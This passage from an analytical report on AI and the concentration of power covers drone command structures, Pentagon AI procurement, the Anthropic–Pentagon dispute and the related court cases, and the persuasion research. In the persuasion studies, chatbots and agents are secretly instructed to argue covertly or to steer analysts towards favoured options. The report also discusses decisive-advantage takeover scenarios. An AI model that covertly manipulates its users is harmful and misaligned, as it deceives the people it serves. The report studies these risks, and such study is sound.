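| Fewest people who can change every drone's software | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The first two rows are identical for all three arrangements, so they can't show whether control is concentrated within the drone command. Command chains are probably the easiest for outsiders to observe, since governments often publish who reports to whom. But outsiders rarely know who can approve a software update, so an assessment based on public information is likely to miss the most dangerous arrangement in the table.

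Another test is whether a unit can still fight after losing contact with headquarters. If drones need a new code from headquarters every hour, headquarters can stop a mutinous wing within an hour, but a plotter who seizes headquarters can disable every loyal wing just as quickly. If the drones need no code, loyal wings can keep resisting the plotter, but mutinous wings can also keep attacking. A high score on this test means control is more dispersed, which is not always safer.

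Resistance to jamming is a poor substitute for the test. The Ukrainian cargo drones fly without satellite navigation, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says secure communications help them navigate. Whoever runs that communications network could presumably ground them.

### The planned American command

The Pentagon has centralised the purchase of drones before centralising their command. In a memo of 29 June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most American drone programmes under a single office that reports to his deputy. According to Defense News' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), the office covers small aerial drones, unmanned boats, ground robots and their swarming software, while the services keep large aircraft. It can order the services to shift money between programmes and stop any system from being deployed.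 The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms.

This gives the office great power over what the forces own but no authority to order a strike. Its influence over software may matter more. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports that the office will enforce common technical standards and open architectures, which let the military combine parts from different suppliers. Open standards make the military less dependent on any one supplier. But if they lead more drones to run the same software, a single flaw or malicious update could affect more of them.

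Independent testers might catch such a problem, but Defense News reports that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, and that the office now oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track purchasing route.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports the timetable, set by a memo of 30 November, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send President Donald Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October.

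A single headquarters does not necessarily mean that one general directs every drone. The approved mission in the memo is to work with industry and the services to build and sustain unmanned capabilities, which sounds more like equipping forces than commanding attacks. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. If that happens, purchasing could become more concentrated while the use of drones becomes more dispersed.

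Accounts differ on whether Congress could stop the plan. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under an existing statute, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. It also says that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the wider budget and buying powers may need legislation. The second account is more convincing because it cites the statute and the precedent of Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. According to the November memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not legislate. Congress can therefore probably limit the command more easily than prevent it.

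The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed its own version, with a separate budget line and authority over operational testing. Once either version exists, the most useful facts will be whether its commander can order an attack without a regional commander's agreement, and who can send software to the whole fleet.

### What is visible of China's programmes

China's government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its military has since displayed many kinds of unmanned aircraft, vehicles and vessels. China publishes very little about who may direct them, so parades and production figures are weak evidence about control.

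Xi Jinping has overall command of the Chinese military as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Most units have both a commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party and guards it against the military's own officers. A fleet of drones under a few operators would need fewer commissars, and the party might decide to rely on control of the software instead. This shift is something to look for, but it is not publicly known whether it has happened.

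China also has leverage over other countries' weapons. It makes many of the small drones and drone parts that both sides have used in the war in Ukraine, and it has restricted exports of some of them. If a state assembles a million drones a year from foreign motors and batteries, measuring its stockpile would overstate its control over its future supply.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, while the ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

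The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch prefers the UN General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3.

An expert group had already agreed, on 4 September, on possible elements of an accord. Its chairman described them at a preparatory meeting, which was automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include requirements that humans exercise enough judgement and control to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that people can understand a weapon's likely effects. Russia told the meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced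 late changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs.

Even a strict rule on human control would not prevent concentration, because one general could satisfy it by personally approving every strike by a fleet of drones. Rules for armed conflict would also do little to restrain a government that used the same drones against protesters. Longview Philanthropy treats concentration as a separate problem from meaningful human control, and asks for research on chains of command that avoid too much central control.

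### Could a lead in AI defeat every rival?

Some forecasters expect AI to give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, define this as superiority great enough to achieve overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The leader could disable its rivals' defences at little cost to itself, then stop them from building comparable AI. The claim needs several conditions to hold together:

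- AI must speed up AI research so much that a small lead grows instead of closing.
- The leader must be able to turn better AI into weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match, and to build enough of them in time.
- The leader must keep control of its own AI systems.
- Rivals must fail to copy, steal or sabotage the leader's AI before the lead becomes decisive.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But the paper predicts much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A lead might therefore produce new hacking tools sooner than a missile shield, which needs flight tests and factories.

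Amadori and colleagues contrast this view with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state prevail over all the others.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. A state can deter an attack without matching the leader's forces, because even a few surviving warheads could destroy several of the leader's cities. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not force the Soviet Union to disarm, although it had few bombs at first.

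One reply is that AI could remove the ability to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks the military advantage from AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors could find hidden launchers, hacking could disable command systems, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

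An example with invented numbers shows how effective a surprise attack and defences against retaliation would have to be. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the attack disables 95 per cent of them, leaving 15. If the leader's defences independently stop each remaining warhead 90 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one gets through is 79 per cent. If they stop each one 99 per cent of the time, the chance is 14 per cent. The defences would have to stop each warhead about 99.93 per cent of the time to bring the chance below one per cent, and nobody could test them against a full retaliation beforehand.

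So the reply describes a way around deterrence, but a leader would need extraordinary confidence to rely on it. A rival that saw the danger coming could also build more warheads, hide them better or attack the leader's data centres first. But the leader might gain a great deal without attacking if the rival lost confidence in its deterrent and gave way. A large enough lead in AI might overcome these obstacles or make the rival give way, but there is no good evidence yet on how large the lead would have to be.

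Control over weapons depends on the chance that a rival could retaliate after the best attack the leader can make, which shares of weapons don't measure. If the leader has 1,900 warheads and its rival has 100, the Herfindahl index is 0.905, which suggests a near-monopoly. Yet the rival can deter an attack if enough of its warheads would survive and get through. If the leader then builds a defence that reliably stops them all, the rival loses its deterrent, but the index stays the same. It also stays the same if the rival regains its deterrent by moving its warheads to submarines that the leader can't find, on missiles that the leader can't intercept. Both governments will keep their estimates of the rival's chance of retaliating secret, and both may be wrong.

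## Power over what people know and believe

Measures of surveillance, hacking and weapons count ways of making people comply against their will. They miss cases where people comply willingly because somebody controls what they know. Suppose a president has a small police force, no political prisoners and the support of 70 per cent of voters, who believe a shrinking economy is booming because they hear so from every broadcaster and AI assistant in the country. Every measure of coercion would be low, yet this president might be harder to remove than a dictator with a large army.

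### Decisions, agendas and wants

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power: winning decisions, setting the agenda and shaping what people want. Suppose a mayor wants police to scan faces at protests, but many residents object.

The mayor could win the decision in an open conflict. For instance, the police might use AI to search councillors' messages for something embarrassing, then threaten two councillors with it before the vote. The mayor could instead keep the matter off the agenda. If software summarises residents' letters for the council, someone could set it to file complaints about face scanning under "technical feedback", so that the council never debates them. Or the mayor could shape what residents want. After years of advice from an assistant that says the cameras keep the city safe, residents might ask for more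 cameras.

Measures of coercion capture the first case because it depends on police and a searchable archive. They capture the second only if someone has to threaten the clerks, and they do not capture the third.

The third dimension is also the most disputed. An observer who claims that the residents' wishes are not really their own may just disagree with them. One way to test this claim is to find out whether people would want something else if they had received different information. Randomised experiments on persuasion can show this for a particular message and issue, but not for a lifetime of influence.

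In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue that a democracy can't let AI agents set its agenda, form its political will or make its final decisions without undermining what makes those activities worthwhile. They also think agents could help people detect manipulation if access to the best models is open and decentralised.

### Converting one kind of power into another

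The sociologist Michael Mann divided social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Coercive capability belongs mainly to the military source and partly to the political one, since the state runs the police. Control over what people believe belongs to the ideological source.

People with one kind of power can often use it to gain another. A rich company can buy drones, and a general who seizes the treasury can pay supporters. A broadcaster that soldiers trust could convince them that the opposition stole an election, and they might then join a coup without being threatened. Fewer soldiers would want to refuse, even though just as many could.

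Measuring only one source of power therefore misses what its holder could soon acquire from another. But converting one kind of power into another can be slow and may fail. A television star with millions of admirers, for example, normally can't command a battalion. An assessor would need to estimate how long the conversion would take and who could stop it, as with City B's four separate camera networks.

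### Rulers who rely on propaganda more than prisons

Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that dictatorships based on mass repression have largely given way to ones that convince the public that their leaders are competent. These leaders use propaganda and buy off or censor the informed minority. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Treisman named Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as a pioneer of this model and Vladimir Putin's Russia, especially in its early years, as another example.

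Guriev and Treisman built a dataset of the methods autocrats use and compared rulers by the decade in which they took power. Political killings and imprisonment were less common under recent autocrats than under earlier ones. Recent autocrats also imposed official ideologies less often and tried harder to conceal the violence they did use. If the theory is right, a fall in killings may mean that a ruler has found an easier way to control people, who are no freer than before.

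If rulers hide violence better than they used to, some of the recorded decline may be concealment, but probably not all of it, because thousands of prisoners are harder to hide than a few murders. The decline also leaves out some kinds of force. Guriev and Treisman accept that informational autocrats may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgencies and in civil wars.

The trend may also have weakened or reversed. Treisman conceded in the same interview that Putin had become somewhat more violently repressive. Grouping rulers by when they took power makes such changes easy to miss, because a ruler who turns brutal after the data end still counts as mild. Iran's killing of protesters in January 2026 shows that rulers can still turn to mass violence when other methods fail.

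The most difficult objection is that violence would also be low if fear worked perfectly. People who remember a massacre may praise the government for decades without believing what they say. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification.

A list experiment can help distinguish fear from belief. Researchers show half of their respondents the names of three politicians and ask only how many they support. The other half see the same three names plus the ruler's. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.8, about 60 per cent of people support the ruler, although no individual has revealed a view. If 80 per cent claim to support the ruler when asked directly, roughly 20 per cent are probably pretending. A small gap between the direct and list results suggests that people mean what they say, though they may still be misinformed.

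Guriev and Treisman expect manipulation to work best in countries at a middling level of development. In rich countries, the informed elite is usually too large to silence, and in poor ones repression is easier. AI could make manipulation harder or easier. If assistants help ordinary people check official claims, the informed group grows. But if most people rely on one assistant, a ruler may need the cooperation of only the few people who write its instructions, instead of hundreds of editors.

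### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on how well AI persuades is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

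| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The canvassers shifted opinion by 6.9 points relative to a non-political chat, so AI had nearly twice their effect. Much of its advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

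In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

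### Eight weeks of covert argument

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue, unlike someone who asks an assistant for a recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what the owner of a popular assistant could do secretly. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

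Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a yes-or-no question about the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points, an effect 21 times as large. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, which makes the open conversation's effect about 11 times as large.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong objection to treating the debating results as a forecast. But the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks and tested the effect of adding arguments. It provides little evidence about an assistant that leaves topics out, which would be power over the agenda.

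A small effect can still matter if it reaches many people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million texts for political campaigns and had about 35,000 conversations with voters, or 1.2 for every hundred messages. If such a campaign texted everyone who opposed a policy, and each conversation had the 21-point effect, it would win over about 0.25 per cent of opponents (0.012 × 21). If 40 per cent of opponents used an assistant with a covert effect of 1 point, it would win over 0.4 per cent. The covert method would persuade slightly more people, although neither would decide many elections, and discovery could harm the company far more than the persuasion helped it.

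AI has not visibly swung an election so far either. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 American midterms. Two of the most notorious attacked Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico, but both candidates won. Foreign operations mostly struggled to find an audience. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more generally that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. However, the midterms are weak evidence about the influence of AI assistants, because an advertisement can't answer a voter's questions and a small foreign operation lacks a large company's audience.

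### Advice on questions where people have no firm view

Covert influence seems to be much stronger when people are making an unfamiliar choice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one of two reasonable options at each of four steps. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a preference the analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases. Only 15 per cent of the analysts explicitly credited the AI with arguments they had taken from it.

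The agents had less effect on the analysts' final recommendations. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all the farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured another approach. These results come from one task in which the agents had instructions to push an approach, so the 86 per cent may not apply elsewhere.

The result still matters for counting decision-makers. Suppose five officials choose between two reasonable policies by majority vote, and each independently has an 86 per cent chance of voting for the policy that the same assistant favours. That policy then wins 98 per cent of the time. Under the voting rule, the smallest sufficient group is three officials, but one person who can set which policy the assistant favours is nearly sufficient.

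Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In a trial with about 4,000 Americans, reported in *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some participants talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their household budget. The assistant mostly recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their spending but left their understanding of the economy largely unchanged, so an opinion survey would have missed most of its influence.

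The owner of a widely used assistant probably has little power to covertly reverse users' political opinions, but considerably more power to influence practical choices they haven't thought much about.

The owner can also decide which positions the assistant will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give suppliers power even if every user had equal access. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* suggests a limit on that power, since small, widely available models can be tuned to persuade as well as very large ones. A campaign that one company refuses to serve could tune its own model, but it could not easily reach as large an audience as the company does.

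Telling people that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect them much. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, this disclosure did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with 3,208 participants in two studies, found that a general warning about AI persuasion did help. The two papers covered different subjects and used different warnings, so both results may be right.

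### Audience share is not influence

The obvious measure of informational concentration is the share of people's news or advice that passes through each AI provider. It adapts audience measures for newspapers and television, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the question. About 65 per cent see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

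The effective number also depends on whether the units counted are assistants or the companies that can alter their underlying models. If three assistants have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of users, the effective number of assistants is about 2.2. If the two largest run on the same company's model, the effective number of companies is about 1.2.

Even a correct share measures only an opportunity to influence people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Audience figures measure only part of the first step. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder. If attention is hard to get, companies that already have an audience would have an advantage.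 Providers with equal audiences may still differ in how persuasive their models are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven they tested and Grok the least.

A provider also has less influence when its users rely on other sources. Suppose half of a population uses one assistant. If each user relies equally on the assistant and nine other sources, the assistant accounts for 5 per cent of the population's attention. If its users rely on nothing else, it accounts for 50 per cent. The number of users is the same in both cases, so attention shares would be a better starting point for AI. The economist Andrea Prat has used shares of this kind to study the power of news companies.

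### Hidden changes and independent sources

One proposed measure is a provider's ability to change its AI's answers without disclosure. It has two parts, which are how few people can make a change and how long outsiders would take to notice. The first depends on access rights, as with police systems, and the second requires regular audits.

A CITP Blog article by Princeton researchers shows how an audit could work. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 Americans let a browser extension ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with the memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting showed how much the answers varied by chance. Only 2 of 576 answers outright recommended how to vote, but with memory on, the answers leaned about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

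An audit that averaged results across all users could have missed this, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans largely cancel out. Small changes also take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level, auditors would need about 1,570 independent answers from before the change and as many from after it. Omissions are even harder to detect, because auditors must think to ask about what is missing.

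Another proposed measure is the availability of independent sources, which should reflect who could silence or alter them. Thirty newspapers should count as fewer than thirty independent sources if one ministry licenses them all, or if their reporters all research stories with the same AI assistant. Availability also doesn't show how many people use a source, and a ruler can safely tolerate a critical newspaper that one per cent of people read. A more informative figure is the share of people who, in a typical week, use at least one source that neither the government nor their main AI provider can change. This figure would still overstate people's independence if they dismiss what that source reports.

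### Information that helps force and information that replaces it

Stead and Hobbs count both unequal access to AI-powered analysis and control over what people believe as epistemic disempowerment, but the two are worth measuring separately. Analysis that shows who organised a protest helps the police arrest the right person, so it increases coercive capability and belongs with the measures of surveillance, where an assessor should count it only once. Convincing people that there is nothing to protest about makes the arrest unnecessary. This kind of control needs a separate figure, because adding it to a coercion score would hide whether a government controls people by force or by shaping their beliefs.

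One system can both persuade people and monitor them. CBS News reports that American campaigns can receive full transcripts of their chatbots' conversations with voters. A campaign might use these to choose its next argument, but a government that jails its critics could use them to identify suspects. The amount of personal data a system collects therefore matters even if the system persuades nobody.

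The two kinds of power can also look alike from outside. Suppose political arrests fall from 10,000 a year to 500. Better information may have let the police pick out the 500 organisers whose arrest frightens everyone else, or propaganda may have left only 500 people who want to protest. A list experiment would help distinguish these explanations. A large gap between public and private support for the ruler would point to fear, and a small one to belief. If researchers could do so without endangering participants, they could then give a random sample of people access to independent news to test how far that belief depends on the ruler's control of information.

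## Companies, armed groups and other non-state holders of power

Companies that own AI assistants may influence what people believe, and some also take a direct part in the use of force. They run the satellites that carry an army's orders, supply the model that sorts its intelligence, or make the parts in its drones. Measures that use states as their unit are poorly suited to tracking this. The Composite Index of National Capability, for example, has no entry for a company or an armed group, so their equipment is either left out or counted in some country's total.

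Suppose three states each have a third of a region's combat drones. The Herfindahl index is 0.33, and the effective number of holders is three. Now suppose all the drones run on one company's software and stop flying unless the company renews their licences every week. Each government can still send only its own drones into action, but the company can ground all of them. The index is still 0.33 because it measures only how the drones are divided among the states.

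### Four rights over a system

Control over a system like this is easier to assess as four separate rights. This classification is a proposal, and "right" here means a power someone holds in law or in practice, whether or not they should.

- The right to own a system is legal title to it, including the power to sell or license it.
- The right to use it is the power to direct it at a task.
- The right to withhold it is the power to stop others from using it, by switching it off, restricting it or refusing to supply the next version.
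- The right to compel its use is the power to make an unwilling owner or operator provide it.

The table applies them to the three cases that follow.

| Right | Claude on American military systems, early 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Anthropic | Anthropic | SpaceX owns the satellites; Ukraine and its donors own many terminals |
| Use | The military and its contractors, within agreed limits | Under the government's order, Americans only | Ukrainian forces, where SpaceX provides coverage |
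| Withhold | Anthropic, but only for future models | Anthropic and the Commerce Department | SpaceX |
| Compel | The Pentagon threatened to, but did not | Nobody tried | Possibly the American government, but it did not openly try |

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and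 lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI permits kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote existing laws. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Both sides accepted that the law limits what the military may do, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may add limits of its own.

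Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. If so, Anthropic would have been part of the smallest sufficient group for any operation that needed one. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

### The blacklisting and two court rulings

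On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, the department might make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defence needs.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it had nothing to do with defence. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), governments normally reserve this label for firms tied to foreign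 adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a judge in California blocked the government's measures in March while the case there proceeded. The appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation challenged there.

On 27 August Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had punished it without due process, and had gone beyond what the law it cited allowed. She treated an email from Michael to Amodei as evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael had written, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

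The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, and that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's speech. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage, not to threaten contractors that openly build safety limits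 into their products.

The two judges also described Anthropic's power differently. Lin found it undisputed that once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the military's copy, or see what users ask it. Katsas thought the company was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. They can both be right, because Anthropic cannot intervene in the model the military already runs, but it can train restrictions into the next one or decline to supply it. Its leverage therefore depends on how long the current version stays useful, as does that of the engineers who maintain a police system.

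National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment or send an update. Suppliers might respond by giving up their power to withhold service. For the Pentagon, that would be an improvement, because a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier's restrictions will stop a weapon from working in battle. It would also remove one of the few outside checks on officials who misuse the system, but the change would not show up in an index of suppliers' market shares.

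The department couldn't quickly do without Claude, and took longer to stop using it than Hegseth had ordered. In early October, just over seven months after his announcement, the department told the BBC that it had stopped, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Until about a week earlier, people familiar with the matter said, the military was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran. Anthropic couldn't stop this use. The model was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which another company, Palantir, operates.

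On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. On television that month, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those would be much broader restrictions than the two limits Lin describes.

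The Pentagon has meanwhile signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If these suppliers are interchangeable, one company's refusal does not keep the Pentagon from getting the technology. But OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Either the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits, or OpenAI's version restricts it less than Anthropic's would have. Amodei took the second view in an internal memo, calling OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know which is right.

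### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models.

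The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American.

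The government relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in late June, that let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

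Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile. It may also recur. Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

### Voluntary access for the government

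Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes how the framework is supposed to work. The National Security Agency tests a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

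The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when anyone else may have the model. The government and a developer could therefore give a small group exclusive access to a model indefinitely without breaking any law.

Sources disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The sceptics have the better case, because a developer that declines to take part knows what happened to Anthropic in June. But outsiders can't check what the framework requires, because the administration reportedly finished it in early August and still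 hadn't published the text in October, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that month.

A separate White House agreement followed on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six companies signed a one-page document promising safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing".

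### Company power or state power

With the June order, the government exercised power through a company's technical control. The Commerce Department could not shut off Mythos 5 itself, so it relied on Anthropic to do so. Either Anthropic or Lutnick could stop access to the model, and both had to consent before anyone abroad could use it. This division of control protects users from the government only if Anthropic wants them to have the model and can resist an order, which it could not do in June.

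The military dispute is more mixed. Anthropic refused the new contract, and the government never carried out its threat to compel it. But the government did punish the refusal and turn to other suppliers, though this took months. The outcome also depended on judges, who belong to the state but don't answer to the defence secretary. Treating "the state" as one holder of power would hide the fact that Lin's injunction restrained the department for more than five months.

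Governments and companies can also gain power together. The Just Security article on the access framework argues that leading developers benefit from controlling access alongside the White House, since smaller firms may find it harder to become trusted partners. A measure that counts every gain for the state as a loss for companies would miss this. Competitors, customers and foreign governments outside the arrangement lose influence.

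### Starlink in Ukraine

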